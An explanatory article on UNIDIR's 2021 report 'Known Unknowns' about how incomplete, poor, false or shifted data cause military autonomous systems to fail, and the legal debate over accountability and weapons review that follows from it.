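# UNIDIR's 2021 report "Known Unknowns" on data problems in military autonomous systems

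## The talks on autonomous weapons and UNIDIR's work before 2021

*Known Unknowns: Data Issues and Military Autonomous Systems*, by Arthur Holland Michel, is a study of how faults in data cause autonomous military systems to fail. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN based in Geneva, published it on 17 May 2021. Microsoft and the governments of Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland sponsored the work. Holland Michel was then an associate researcher at UNIDIR. He had founded the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in the United States, co-directed it from 2012 to 2020, and written a book on aerial surveillance.

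The central claim of "Known Unknowns" is that an autonomous system performs as its designers intend only if it collects data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data for which they developed and tested it. Such data are hard to collect in war, so these systems will inevitably fail in ways that no one can foresee individually. Holland Michel calls these failures "known unknowns". In the press release from UNIDIR (2021), he concedes that all complex weapon systems fail, but says autonomous systems differ because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

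The term "autonomous weapon system" usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on a single definition.

### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its bans and restrictions are set out in protocols, and the member states (the "High Contracting Parties") can add new ones. Expert groups have prepared such protocols before. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) cites the 1995 protocol, which pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. The campaign wanted the same kind of ban on autonomous weapons.

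The parties decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a text. Acheson (2019) writes in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* that every state has "an absolute veto" over every decision. Ray Acheson followed the talks for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that wants a ban. The complaint is partisan, but its description of the rule is accurate.

Informal expert meetings on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the term used in the Geneva talks, began in 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted 87 participating states that year and 94 in 2016. The CCW's 2016 review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Every CCW party is a member of the group, according to *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Other states, academics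 and civil society groups may also attend.

By 2019 the delegations disagreed about how to address autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists the options. Some states called for a binding treaty with prohibitions, and others for a non-binding political declaration. Others preferred better national reviews of new weapons, or held that existing law already covered the matter.

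They could all accept a list of eleven guiding principles. The British campaign group Article 36 (2019) notes that ten of them date from 2018 and that the 2019 version added only one paragraph. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting*, the new paragraph concerns human-machine interaction, which should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. The CCW parties adopted the full list, which is not binding, in November 2019.

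The principle most relevant to Holland Michel's subject is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a guide to the institute's research for GGE delegates, quotes this principle alongside another, that states must ensure accountability by, among other things, operating such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. The two principles rule out holding the machine accountable, but they do not settle which human is accountable for a failure that nobody in the chain could have predicted.

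The pandemic then disrupted the talks. The GGE held a session in September 2020 but issued no report that year, which left it little time before the next review conference, due in 2021.

### What the law of war requires of an attack

Nobody in the GGE disputed that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. Three IHL duties came up constantly in the talks.

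Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

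These duties require people to judge in advance. A commander who weighs expected harm needs some idea of what the weapon will do, and if it behaves differently in the field than it did in trials, the estimate becomes less accurate without anyone noticing. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) records that delegates discussed this problem that year, when they considered whether autonomy in a weapon's critical functions makes it harder for commanders to apply the three duties. Many delegations said that only humans can comply with IHL, while a few replied that autonomous systems might make fewer errors than earlier weapons and so spare civilians. The strength of that reply depends on how the systems perform outside the test range, which depends largely on data.

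### How data enter a learning system

Some autonomous systems follow fixed rules written by engineers. A weapon might fire at anything that crosses a line, for example, but even that weapon needs sensor data to detect the crossing. Much of the debate is about machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples.

To train a program to recognise tanks in camera images, developers collect many images, and people label each one "tank" or "no tank". The program is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. An optimisation procedure measures how far the program's answers are from the labels and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this until further adjustment gains little. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* describes this method, called supervised learning,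 and notes that it assumes the training data are comprehensive and represent the environment where the system will operate. According to the paper, that assumption "rarely holds" in defence because operational data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading.

Developers test the trained program by running it on images they kept out of training, or by taking the whole machine to a range, and counting the mistakes. If the program gets 2 per cent of the test images wrong, that error rate is a guide to its performance on a battlefield only to the extent that the battlefield looks like the test images. The people who chose those images may have taken them from the same places, seasons and cameras as the training data, in which case the test can miss mistakes the program would make in other conditions.

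Once a system is in use, its data come from its own sensors. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019) lists the signals that military sensors detect, including radio waves, sound, heat, light and ground vibrations. These data have no labels. The program computes an answer for any input, and the operator often has no correct answer to compare it with.

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, occurs when the data a system encounters in use differ from the data used to develop it. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the resulting loss of performance a critical weakness of machine-learning systems, in medicine and finance as well as war. Errors are much harder to check after an air strike than in a hospital, which can follow up its patients to find out which diagnoses were wrong.

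### What the GGE and UNIDIR had already said about data

The GGE on LAWS discussed data before 2021, mostly in terms of bias. The group's 2019 report mentions possible bias in the data sets behind algorithms. According to Acheson, an earlier draft also warned that skewed data could weaken, entrench or magnify social prejudices, including those of gender and race, and this warning was removed although no delegation had objected to it. Ireland and South Africa asked why and got no real answer. The chair's summary partly supports this account. It contains almost the same wording, but as a question that delegates had raised, in a document reserved for points not yet ready for consensus. The full group had therefore agreed on little about data except that training data might be biased.

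By then, UNIDIR had given delegates a more exact account of the problem in its 2018 primer, *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. The primer defines bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, legal or moral, and an algorithm can meet one while violating another. For example, a loan program that uses race to predict defaults may be statistically accurate but illegal.

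The primer traces bias to five sources. Training data may not match the conditions where the system is used, sometimes differing in something as slight as soil composition. An algorithm may use information it should ignore, as the loan program does. Its designers may build in wrong assumptions, for example about how common a certain kind of object is. Commanders may send a system made for open terrain into a crowded city. They may also misunderstand what a system does. For example, a commander may believe that a weapon distinguishes friendly ships from enemy ships when it actually fires on every ship that crosses a boundary. The weapon will then fire on friendly ships that cross and spare hostile ships that wait outside.

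Much of this can be fixed in principle. Developers who know how far the training data differ from the conditions of use can correct for the gap statistically. But UNIDIR warns that they rarely know its full extent, and that good training data from the theatre of operations may be impossible to get. The primer concludes that nobody is likely to be able to predict such a weapon's behaviour accurately in every case, which is close to the argument of the 2021 report.

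Its evidence came from civilian life, though, since hardly anyone had written about bias in weapons. One example is the software that American courts used to estimate whether a prisoner would reoffend. The software had learned from arrest records, so it predicted arrest, but judges and parole boards read its scores as predictions of crime. The analogy shows how a weapon could fail in the same way, but not how often that would happen.

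Lydia Kostopoulos, a consultant on technology and national security, wrote the 2019 primer on data. It opens by criticising the international discussion for dealing far more with algorithms than with the data they run on. Kostopoulos follows data through what she calls a chain of creation, collection, organisation and use, and looks for the human choices at each stage. For example, an analyst who has learned that a certain air manoeuvre is a form of deception may label every instance of it as deception, and an algorithm trained on those labels learns the same mistake.

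The more novel part of the primer is its discussion of adversaries. Kostopoulos expects them to corrupt training sets, jam sensors or flood them with noise, and steal training data to work out how a weapon will react. In one of her examples, an attacker alters the labels so that a system recognises ambulances and hospitals as valid targets. The primer explains well what can happen to data but covers the consequences only thinly. It ends with questions for policymakers, including what indicators could help operators and commanders judge the quality of the data behind their tools.

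"The Black Box, Unlocked", Holland Michel's first large study for the institute, examined predictability and understandability from the perspective of the people who have to rely on the system. UNIDIR published it on 22 September 2020, while the GGE was in session, and put its author on an online panel for delegates the next day. In its list of publications, UNIDIR explains the two terms as meaning that AI should do what people expect it to do, and for intelligible reasons. According to the press release, UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), states had made both ideas central to the debate without being clear about what they meant or how to measure them.

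According to Spazian and colleagues, the study found that a system's predictability and understandability vary with its environment and with how well the people involved understand it, so engineers cannot certify them just once. The metrics needed to verify these qualities also remained an open technical problem. Holland Michel therefore proposed preparatory steps. *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, a short notice on the website AI-Regulation, lists five, including a common vocabulary, standard metrics, and an assessment of whether training and testing can account for unpredictable behaviour.

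UNIDIR's earlier work also covered accidents. Its 2016 paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* argued that autonomous weapons may fail in harmful ways that nobody anticipates, and that teaming them with humans would not be enough to prevent this. The debate at the time centred on who would be responsible for a machine's attacks, and the paper argued that this focus left out much of the potential for accidents.

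Parts of the 2021 argument had already appeared in separate publications. Holland Michel still had to extend the discussion from bias to other data problems, such as gaps, poor quality and false data, and to show how they cause failures that testing misses. The legal side was even less developed. Rules that depend on what a military could have expected are awkward to apply when it knows its weapon will fail but not how or when. Neither the GGE's principles nor the earlier primers had explained what a military should do in that position.

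## May 2021: how the report explains failures caused by data

Holland Michel's argument rests on a few ways data can go wrong. Spazian and colleagues, in a guide to UNIDIR's research that he co-wrote, list the four most common. Data can be incomplete, low-quality, or false, and what a system encounters in use can differ from what its developers worked with. They write that every autonomous system is vulnerable to such problems.

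### The four data issues

Data are incomplete when they lack something the system needs to give a correct answer. Smoke may hide half of a vehicle, or a damaged sensor may stop recording. Unless the developers have built in a check for gaps, the program computes an answer from whatever data it receives, and that answer looks the same as one based on complete data. Holland Michel gave an example in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, published the same day as the report. Fully autonomous weapons might be used to attack only other machines, such as drones, but he said "you're back to square one" if such a weapon attacks people because it collected incomplete data about a building.

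Low-quality data may cover the whole scene but show it badly. Dust, smoke and vibration can obscure or damage cameras and radars, according to an article in *The Economist* of 29 May 2021, reposted in Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*. A digital image is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, so anything that changes those numbers can change how a classifier labels the image. Holland Michel gave the magazine the hypothetical example of a speck of dust on a sensor that might, in a particular light, lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as military.

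Incorrect or false data can be sharp and complete yet describe something that is not there. Enemies have good reason to supply such data. Pedestrians do not try to fool self-driving cars, as the *Economist* article points out, but soldiers work hard to blend into foliage. Enemies can also use spoofing, which means deliberately feeding false signals to a sensor or system. A hypothetical autonomous scout in *Popular Science* takes its location from a nearby phone tower. An adversary feeds it a false position, and the scout marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers. The program calculates correctly, so engineers who checked only the program would find nothing wrong.

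Discrepancies are harder to notice because the data may be complete, sharp and accurate, yet differ from the data the developers used. This happens when armies move to new places, seasons change, or enemies adopt new equipment and tactics. In an example from *The Economist*, a weapon trained on pictures of Russian uniforms will be less reliable against Chinese ones.

The US Army Research Laboratory has measured an effect of this kind. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a UNIDIR primer that cites "Known Unknowns" several times, describes the experiment. The researchers tested a classifier trained on pictures taken from the ground on aerial views of subjects such as people, buildings and tanks. It did badly on pictures from directly overhead and improved as the camera moved away and the angle flattened. They concluded that this might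 have been because the flatter views looked more like the training pictures. Varying the angle made it easy to see that the remedy was to retrain the classifier with more overhead images.

A single cause can produce several of these issues at once. Smoke hides part of a scene and blurs the rest, and if the developers trained the program only on clear images, the smoke also creates a discrepancy. A filter that rejects blurred images would help with the smoke but would let images of the Chinese uniforms through.

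### Where bias comes from

Bias is a systematic error, so the mistakes repeatedly affect the same kinds of people, objects or places. Suppose two classifiers each get 5 per cent of vehicles wrong. The first makes its mistakes at random, while the second makes nearly all of them on farm trucks from a region that its developers never photographed. The second is far more dangerous to farmers in that region, even though the overall scores are identical.

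Any of the four data issues can produce bias if it affects some groups more than others. Developers may leave a group out of the training data or have only poor images of it. People labeling the images may make the same mistake each time. A data set balanced for one country may be unbalanced for another. Deng lists bias as a common quality problem alongside incomplete and inaccurate data, but bias often results from those two problems. It can also arise from the design and deployment errors that UNIDIR's 2018 primer described, even when the data has no faults.

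Removing a sensitive category from the data does not remove the bias. Deng quotes Katherine Chandler's warning, in another UNIDIR study, that a model given no explicit information about gender may still pick up gender norms from uniforms or evidence of weapons. If most of the fighters in the training images are men in a certain kind of clothing, the model can learn to treat that clothing as evidence that a person is a fighter, even when civilians wear it.

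### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is the statistical form of a discrepancy. Let x be what the sensors record, such as an image, and y the correct answer, such as "tank". P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that image together with that answer. A shift has occurred when

P_development(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

The probability of seeing an image x with correct answer y is P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability of the answer given the image. Either factor can change. Fog changes P(x), the mix of images, but the correct answer for a tank in fog is still "tank", and a better camera might help. If an enemy starts to move troops in civilian vans, P(y | x) changes. The vans look the same as before but the correct answer may now be different, so a better camera would not help.

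An invented example shows how a shift affects a test score. A classifier is right 98 per cent of the time in clear weather and 70 per cent of the time in fog. Its developers test it on a set of images of which 10 per cent show fog:

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%.

The military then uses it on a coast where 60 per cent of the images show fog:

0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 70% = 81.2%.

The classifier's error rate has risen from 4.8 to 18.8 per cent, although nobody has changed the classifier and the test result was correct for the test images.

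A change in how often targets appear can cause similar problems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program detects 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. In a test where half the vehicles are tanks, 95 per cent of its alerts are correct. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, 10,000 vehicles would produce 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 16 per cent of the alerts would be correct. The program's error rates are the same in both places, but a commander who had seen only the test would trust the alerts on the road far too much.

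### What makes a failure a "known unknown"

The developers in the fog example could have predicted the fall in accuracy, because they had measured the classifier in fog and needed only a weather forecast to work out the new score. Holland Michel is concerned with conditions that nobody measured.

Suppose that on the same coast 40 per cent of the images are clear, 50 per cent show fog, and 10 per cent show a condition absent from every test. In one possible example, from Popular Science, an infrared sensor picks up the heat of several radiators standing close together, and the program classifies them as people. The clear and foggy images contribute 74.2 percentage points to the overall accuracy. The untested condition could add anywhere from 0 to 10 points because nobody has measured its error rate, so the total lies between 74.2 and 84.2 per cent. Calculating even that range requires knowing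 that the untested condition makes up a tenth of the images, which nobody would know in practice.

In the report, "known unknown" means that the military knows its weapon will meet conditions missing from the tests and will handle some of them badly, but doesn't know which ones or when. This is because a battlefield will always contain more variability than "the limited sample of data" on which developers build and verify a system, according to the report as quoted in Popular Science. More testing can cover some of the missing conditions, but not all of them.

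"Inevitable" here means that a failure is close to certain over a long enough service life, not that every mission will go wrong. If a weapon has one chance in a thousand of failing each time it is used, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 uses is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The assumption of independence is optimistic, though, because a thousand drones with the same software share the same blind spots. A new camouflage pattern could defeat all of them in the same week.

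Militaries can also reduce the range of conditions a system faces. Deng gives the example of the Israeli Guardium, an uncrewed ground vehicle that operated autonomously only along the well-mapped and relatively static border with Gaza. The argument in "Known Unknowns" is much weaker for a machine on a fixed route than for one that must find its way through an unfamiliar city.

### Demonstrations on cars, apples and people

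The *Popular Science* article describes several real errors. Its author, the journalist Kelsey Atherton, does not say which of them come from the report.

In one example, from October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm and boasted that it could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The demonstration video marked a person walking in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. A single video provides no error rate, and the article does not name the company. But a company would normally choose favourable material for a presentation, so the mistake is stronger evidence of a weakness than it would be in a stress test.

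The other two experiments used civilian systems. In one, published in 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. In the other, OpenAI researchers reported in 2021 that CLIP, the company's general image model, classified an apple as an iPod when it had a paper label reading "iPod" stuck to it. CLIP had learned from pictures paired with text, so words in a picture could outweigh the object they were attached to. Atherton suggests that a robot clearing explosives might similarly pass over a bomb labelled "soccer ball".

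Both tricks were inexpensive, and neither required the attacker to change the program. The experiments are good evidence of how image classifiers can fail, but they do not establish that the tricks would work against a weapon, and they are weak evidence of how often any particular weapon would fail. A bomb-disposal robot, for example, might also carry a chemical or metal detector, and its developers might never use a model that responds to writing.

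In a more recent paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings (2026) finds that by far the largest category of self-driving car crashes involves possible false detections. The car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist and is hit from behind. Self-driving cars are rear-ended in 50 per cent of their crashes, compared with around 30 per cent for human drivers. This difference alone does not prove that false detections are to blame, since a car that brakes more cautiously than people expect would also get hit from behind. Cummings reports some evidence that shadows cause false detections, and low sun that washes out the sensors may also contribute. The cause remains unclear even though these cars drive on public roads, where nobody is trying to deceive the sensors.

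### How one error spreads

According to Spazian and colleagues, "Known Unknowns" treats autonomous weapons as "systems of systems" in which algorithms work with sensors, control interfaces and moving parts. A mistake in one component becomes the input of the next, and Holland Michel calls the results "cascading effects".

In an email to Popular Science, he gave the example of a reconnaissance drone. Because of spoofing or bad data, the drone classifies an area as very unlikely to contain civilians, and soldiers act on that assessment. They would not necessarily know that it was faulty, and in a fast-moving situation they might have no time to check it. The drone is unarmed, and humans decide whether to attack. Human control over that decision therefore does not prevent this kind of failure if the humans rely on the machine for their information about the target.

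Soldiers can guard against an error they have heard about. If tests had shown that a camera confuses trees with people, they would look twice at trees, but they have no such reason to doubt a reading that comes from the radiators. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the magazine that deep learning makes this worse, because a soldier cannot easily judge a recommendation without knowing how the machine reached it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists undetected failures in real-world use among the main risks of AI weapons, and attributes them to gaps in validation combined with too much trust in the output.

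Speed also removes chances to catch the mistake. Deng describes "edge analytics", in which the machine that collects the data also analyses them and delivers the result on the spot. Militaries want this because it shortens the delay between analysis and action, but it means that no analyst elsewhere looks at the raw images first.

Errors can also spread between machines. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, warns that groups of autonomous systems introduce vulnerabilities that may not appear when engineers test one system alone. Spazian and colleagues write that hidden interactions can create feedback loops within a system or between several systems, and that such effects may be more likely where machine learning is involved.

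### Are these failures unique to autonomous systems?

Holland Michel told UNIDIR's press office that autonomous systems are "unique" because their failure modes are wide-ranging, inevitable and unforeseeable. Taken literally, this is too strong, because UNIDIR had already accepted in a 2016 paper on accidents that any complex, hazardous technology can cause harm that its designers did not intend (summarised in the publications list of UNIDIR, 2021).

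Bad sensor readings also long predate modern machine learning. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* explains that computers on the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for the engines of intercontinental missiles. The actual data differed from what was expected, and the failure was about as unforeseeable as any in Holland Michel's report.

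A duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, prevented a disaster because he had time to doubt the alarm. *Scientific American* argues that an autonomous system would have fired given the same inputs. That depends on the design, since engineers could have required radar confirmation before any launch. But the comparison does show that an autonomous weapon may already have attacked by mistake in a situation where an early-warning system would only have given a person a false report.

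"Wide" is the easiest of the three adjectives to defend. A conventional shell can fail in many ways, but it does not have to interpret its surroundings. A classifier must give an answer for every scene it meets, and its developers cannot read its learned rules line by line to find where they fail. The claim works better as one about degree. Autonomous systems, especially those that learn from data, have many more ways to fail than older weapons, and people have fewer chances to notice in time.

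### Why military data are scarce

Developers could reduce these failures with more examples from real operations, but such examples are hard to get. Forces seldom send drones out specifically to build a data set. Deng notes that a drone that flies high photographs everything from steep angles, so its images may be largely irrelevant to a drone that flies low. Some of the most important events are rare, and secrecy makes existing data harder to share, even among allies.

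Armed forces also struggle to use the data they already have. Deng cites a 2020 survey of US defence personnel in which only 13 per cent of active-duty staff and 32 per cent of civilians said their agency had systems to label data effectively. Among active-duty staff, 65 per cent said warfighters spend more time looking for the right data than using them. Britain, Canada and Australia described similar problems in their 2021 defence data strategies. Developers may therefore lack the labelled examples they need to train a classifier, even when sensors have recorded plenty of data.

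### Data from real battlefields

The war in Ukraine has made records of actual combat more valuable. *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* (Kot, Nebe and Taddeo, 2025) explains that drone companies routinely log their flights. When an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, the log records the disruption, and developers can use it to make the next version more resistant. The same data would be very hard to collect on a quiet test range.

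Access is the main obstacle. Kot and colleagues reviewed the published policies of eight Western countries and NATO and found that all of them valued battlefield data, but only Germany, Britain and the United States had policies that gave them some control over it. Only the United States had policies for using the data to develop AI, and disputes over intellectual property severely weakened those policies. American law generally ties the government's rights over technical data to who paid for the development, so a company that invested its own money can keep much of the data to itself. The British defence ministry has complained that suppliers hold much of its data.

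As of September 2025, combat data existed in growing quantities but often sat in separate company archives. Better access would bring risks of its own. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* warns that these weapons could normalise mass surveillance because they combine military data with civilian, biometric and social-media records. Ukrainian data would not solve the technical problem either. They show how drones behave under the jamming used in that war, and a classifier trained on them could face another distribution shift in a different climate or against a different enemy.

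### Synthetic data

Developers can make up for some of the shortage with synthetic data, which they generate artificially and use in place of recorded data or alongside it. Deng describes three broad methods. Developers can write rules that produce the data, simulate many interacting "agents" and record what happens, or train a deep-learning model to produce new examples. Diffusion models, which use the third method, learn to remove noise from corrupted images and can then generate new images.

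These methods give developers control that recorded data do not. Developers can show the same tank from every angle and in every light, and the computer can label each image automatically. They can also add rare cases, such as the primer's example of people standing on their roofs to escape a flood, which a rescue drone should recognise but few real images show. A technique called SMOTE creates extra examples of an under-represented class so that larger classes do not outweigh it.

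The measured gain that Deng reports comes from an air quality study, in which a prediction model performed better when trained on synthetic data than on the original data, possibly because the synthetic data filled gaps left by a failed sensor. This is encouraging for incomplete data, but it is far easier to check a pollution prediction than to check whether a system has correctly recognised a fighter. In 2023 Deng still described the use of synthetic data in international security as mostly experimental and exploratory.

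The main technical risk of synthetic data is the "reality gap", the subtle differences between simulated data and the real world. Sophisticated models often learn to exploit small quirks of a simulation and then perform worse outside it. In the notation used earlier, P_synthetic(x, y) differs from P_use(x, y), so synthetic data meant to reduce distribution shift can introduce a new shift. It may also amplify biases in the original set, and too much of it can make a model fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Attackers can also poison synthetic data, although Deng thinks this is less likely than with real data, which often comes from distant or uncontrolled places.

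Synthetic data are most useful for conditions that developers have already thought of. Developers can generate thousands of examples of tanks in fog, but they can't simulate radiators unless someone thinks to include them. Simulations with many agents help a little because the agents' interactions can produce behaviour that nobody planned, but they still contain only the kinds of objects, people and weather that the developers put in.

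## May 2021: responsibility, legal review and the report's recommendations

Holland Michel's legal argument starts from the difficulty of blaming anyone for a failure that nobody thought to test for. This account of his argument and recommendations relies on the guide for GGE delegates by Spazian and colleagues, who credit each finding to the UNIDIR study it came from.

### The accountability paradox

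Spazian and colleagues write that a military has no duty to plan for a data problem on a mission if the review and risk assessment done before the weapon's use gave no specific reason to expect it. If the problem then causes unintended harm, nobody could reasonably be held responsible for ignoring it. But all autonomous systems fail, and a military that knows this may already have reason to expect harm, even without knowing when or how it will happen. The guide calls this the "known unknowns" paradox.

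Suppose an army sends an armed drone to search a farming valley for armoured vehicles. The drone has passed its legal review and completed 3,000 trials without a mistake, but nobody has tested it on wet farm machinery in low light. At dusk, after a rain shower, it classifies an irrigation truck as an armoured vehicle and attacks, killing four farm workers.

The commander can answer that the test record contained nothing about trucks, rain or dusk. A prosecutor can reply that the commander knew the valley would contain things no test had covered and that the drone would sooner or later misread one of them. Both are right, because the commander could not have foreseen this particular error but could have foreseen an error of this general kind. The guide leaves open which of the two should count.

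Neither position works alone. If only specific warnings count, an army can reduce its responsibility by testing less. The lack of a warning should therefore excuse a commander only if the reviewers looked properly for problems. But if general knowledge is enough, almost any use of a weapon becomes blameworthy, since every commander knows that weapons sometimes fail.

Calling failures inevitable may also make it harder to assign blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) makes this point about misclassifications in machine learning, building on Helen Nissenbaum's observation that people describe software bugs as natural hazards of any substantial system. A defence lawyer in the valley case could quote "Known Unknowns" to present the failure as unavoidable.

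Civil law has a similar problem. In *An Education Theory of Fault For Autonomous Systems*, Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) ask how the makers and users of self-driving cars, or even "smart" thermostats, can be at fault for behaviour they could not reasonably have anticipated. Holland Michel raised a similar question about weapons when speaking to Popular Science, but did not answer it there.

### A duty to limit use

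One solution would be a duty to restrict a weapon because of general uncertainty about how it will perform. The army could keep the drone to a road that civilians have left, let it attack only in full daylight, or have an operator confirm each target. None of these limits depends on foreseeing the wet truck. After the strike, investigators would ask whether the commander had taken reasonable steps to keep an unknown error from killing people, which is much easier to answer than whether the commander could have predicted this one. The IHL duty of precaution already offers some support for this approach, because it covers the choice of weapons and methods as well as targets.

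This would resolve much of the paradox, but someone would still have to decide how strict the duty is. A rule against using the drone wherever something untested might turn up would exclude nearly every battlefield, and a commander who knows that failures happen still doesn't know how much restriction is enough. The limits also depend on what people think to restrict, and a daylight rule would have saved the farm workers more or less by luck.

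If the army respects every limit and the drone still hits a truck, there may be no individual at fault. The state could still pay compensation, but that is different from holding someone responsible.

Requiring people to understand and anticipate such systems may also give them a heavier burden of responsibility than they bear for conventional weapons, according to Spazian and colleagues' summary of UNIDIR's 2016 paper on accidents.

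### Heller's reply: soldiers make mistakes too

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, thinks critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that no soldier meets. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that bias, emotion and physical limits badly distort soldiers' decisions in combat. He predicts that machines will eventually comply with IHL better than people do.

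Heller also argues that war already has an accountability gap. Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* quotes his example of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who fired it is not criminally responsible if he did not suspect that it might malfunction. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank is not criminally responsible either. In the valley, a tired gunner who honestly mistook the truck for an armoured vehicle would not have committed a war crime either. Heller thinks the gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one.

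The missile example is less decisive than it looks. Any soldier knows in general that missiles sometimes malfunction, so "did not suspect" must mean that he had no specific warning, which is also the commander's defence in the drone case. Heller has shown that the law already accepts a milder form of the paradox, but not that it should accept more of it.

The *Harvard National Security Journal* published two replies in 2025. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite "Known Unknowns" for the claim that systems using AI throughout an attack will probably suffer from faulty data and limited test samples. They also examine the accuracy figures behind Heller's optimism, which are weak evidence of how a system would perform on a battlefield. The figure of 94.78 per cent for object recognition came from a company's own material, and the figure of nearly 95 per cent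 for weapon detection came from a promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, accepts that an accountability gap exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. She suggests that the word "mistake" can hide failures that run through a whole targeting process. The analyst blames the commander for demanding an unrealistic estimate, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone can believe that someone else was responsible.

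Bo also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human and machine error rates. Armed forces mostly plan to combine people with AI, so both will contribute to many of the errors, and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She expects criminal law to shift from intention towards knowledge and risk, so the harm that developers and users could foresee would become important. She warns that courts may hold the wrong person responsible. In some aviation accidents, pilots continued to take the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She notes that nobody has yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI targeting system, so this part of her argument is a forecast.

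Her approach suits the valley case better than Heller's because it covers the developers and reviewers as well as the commander. But a test based on foreseeable risk raises the paradox again, because a court would still have to decide whether knowing that the drone would fail in some way counts as foreseeing the risk.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concedes that the criticisms about data and testing are serious, but says they apply equally to soldiers, whom no army can train for every circumstance. Machines can practise in more situations because they do not need sleep, and their trainers do not have to recreate the fear of death. Heller would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers do, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. He thinks autonomous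 weapons may meet that standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

Putting the burden of proof on the state is sensible, but the state needs a reliable failure rate for a particular place and kind of fighting, and the data problems in "Known Unknowns" make that rate hard to get. Extra practice helps only with the situations that trainers include. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones, which is fairer than comparing machines with humans. This deals with Bo's point about mixed teams, though it needs just as much data. If Heller is right that machines would kill fewer civilians, that would be a strong reason to use them, but somebody would still have to answer for the four farm workers, and his rejoinder does not return to that question.

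### What a legal review would have to check

In a legal review, a state checks whether it can lawfully use a weapon before it does so. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct these reviews and determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Each state runs its own reviews, often in secret. Spazian and colleagues cite the GGE's 2018 report, which noted that reviews lack uniformity as a result and raised the question of whether a self-learning system would need a new review each time it changed itself.

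Legal reviewers can measure a rifle's accuracy and the wounds it causes, and the results will hold in most places. With an autonomous weapon, they also have to predict what it will do. UNIDIR's 2020 study, "The Black Box, Unlocked", recommended reviews that measure reliability in the intended environment and model how a system could fail. "Known Unknowns" adds three checks. It gives little detail on who should carry them out, but the duty to review falls on the state, which would depend on the developers for most of the evidence.

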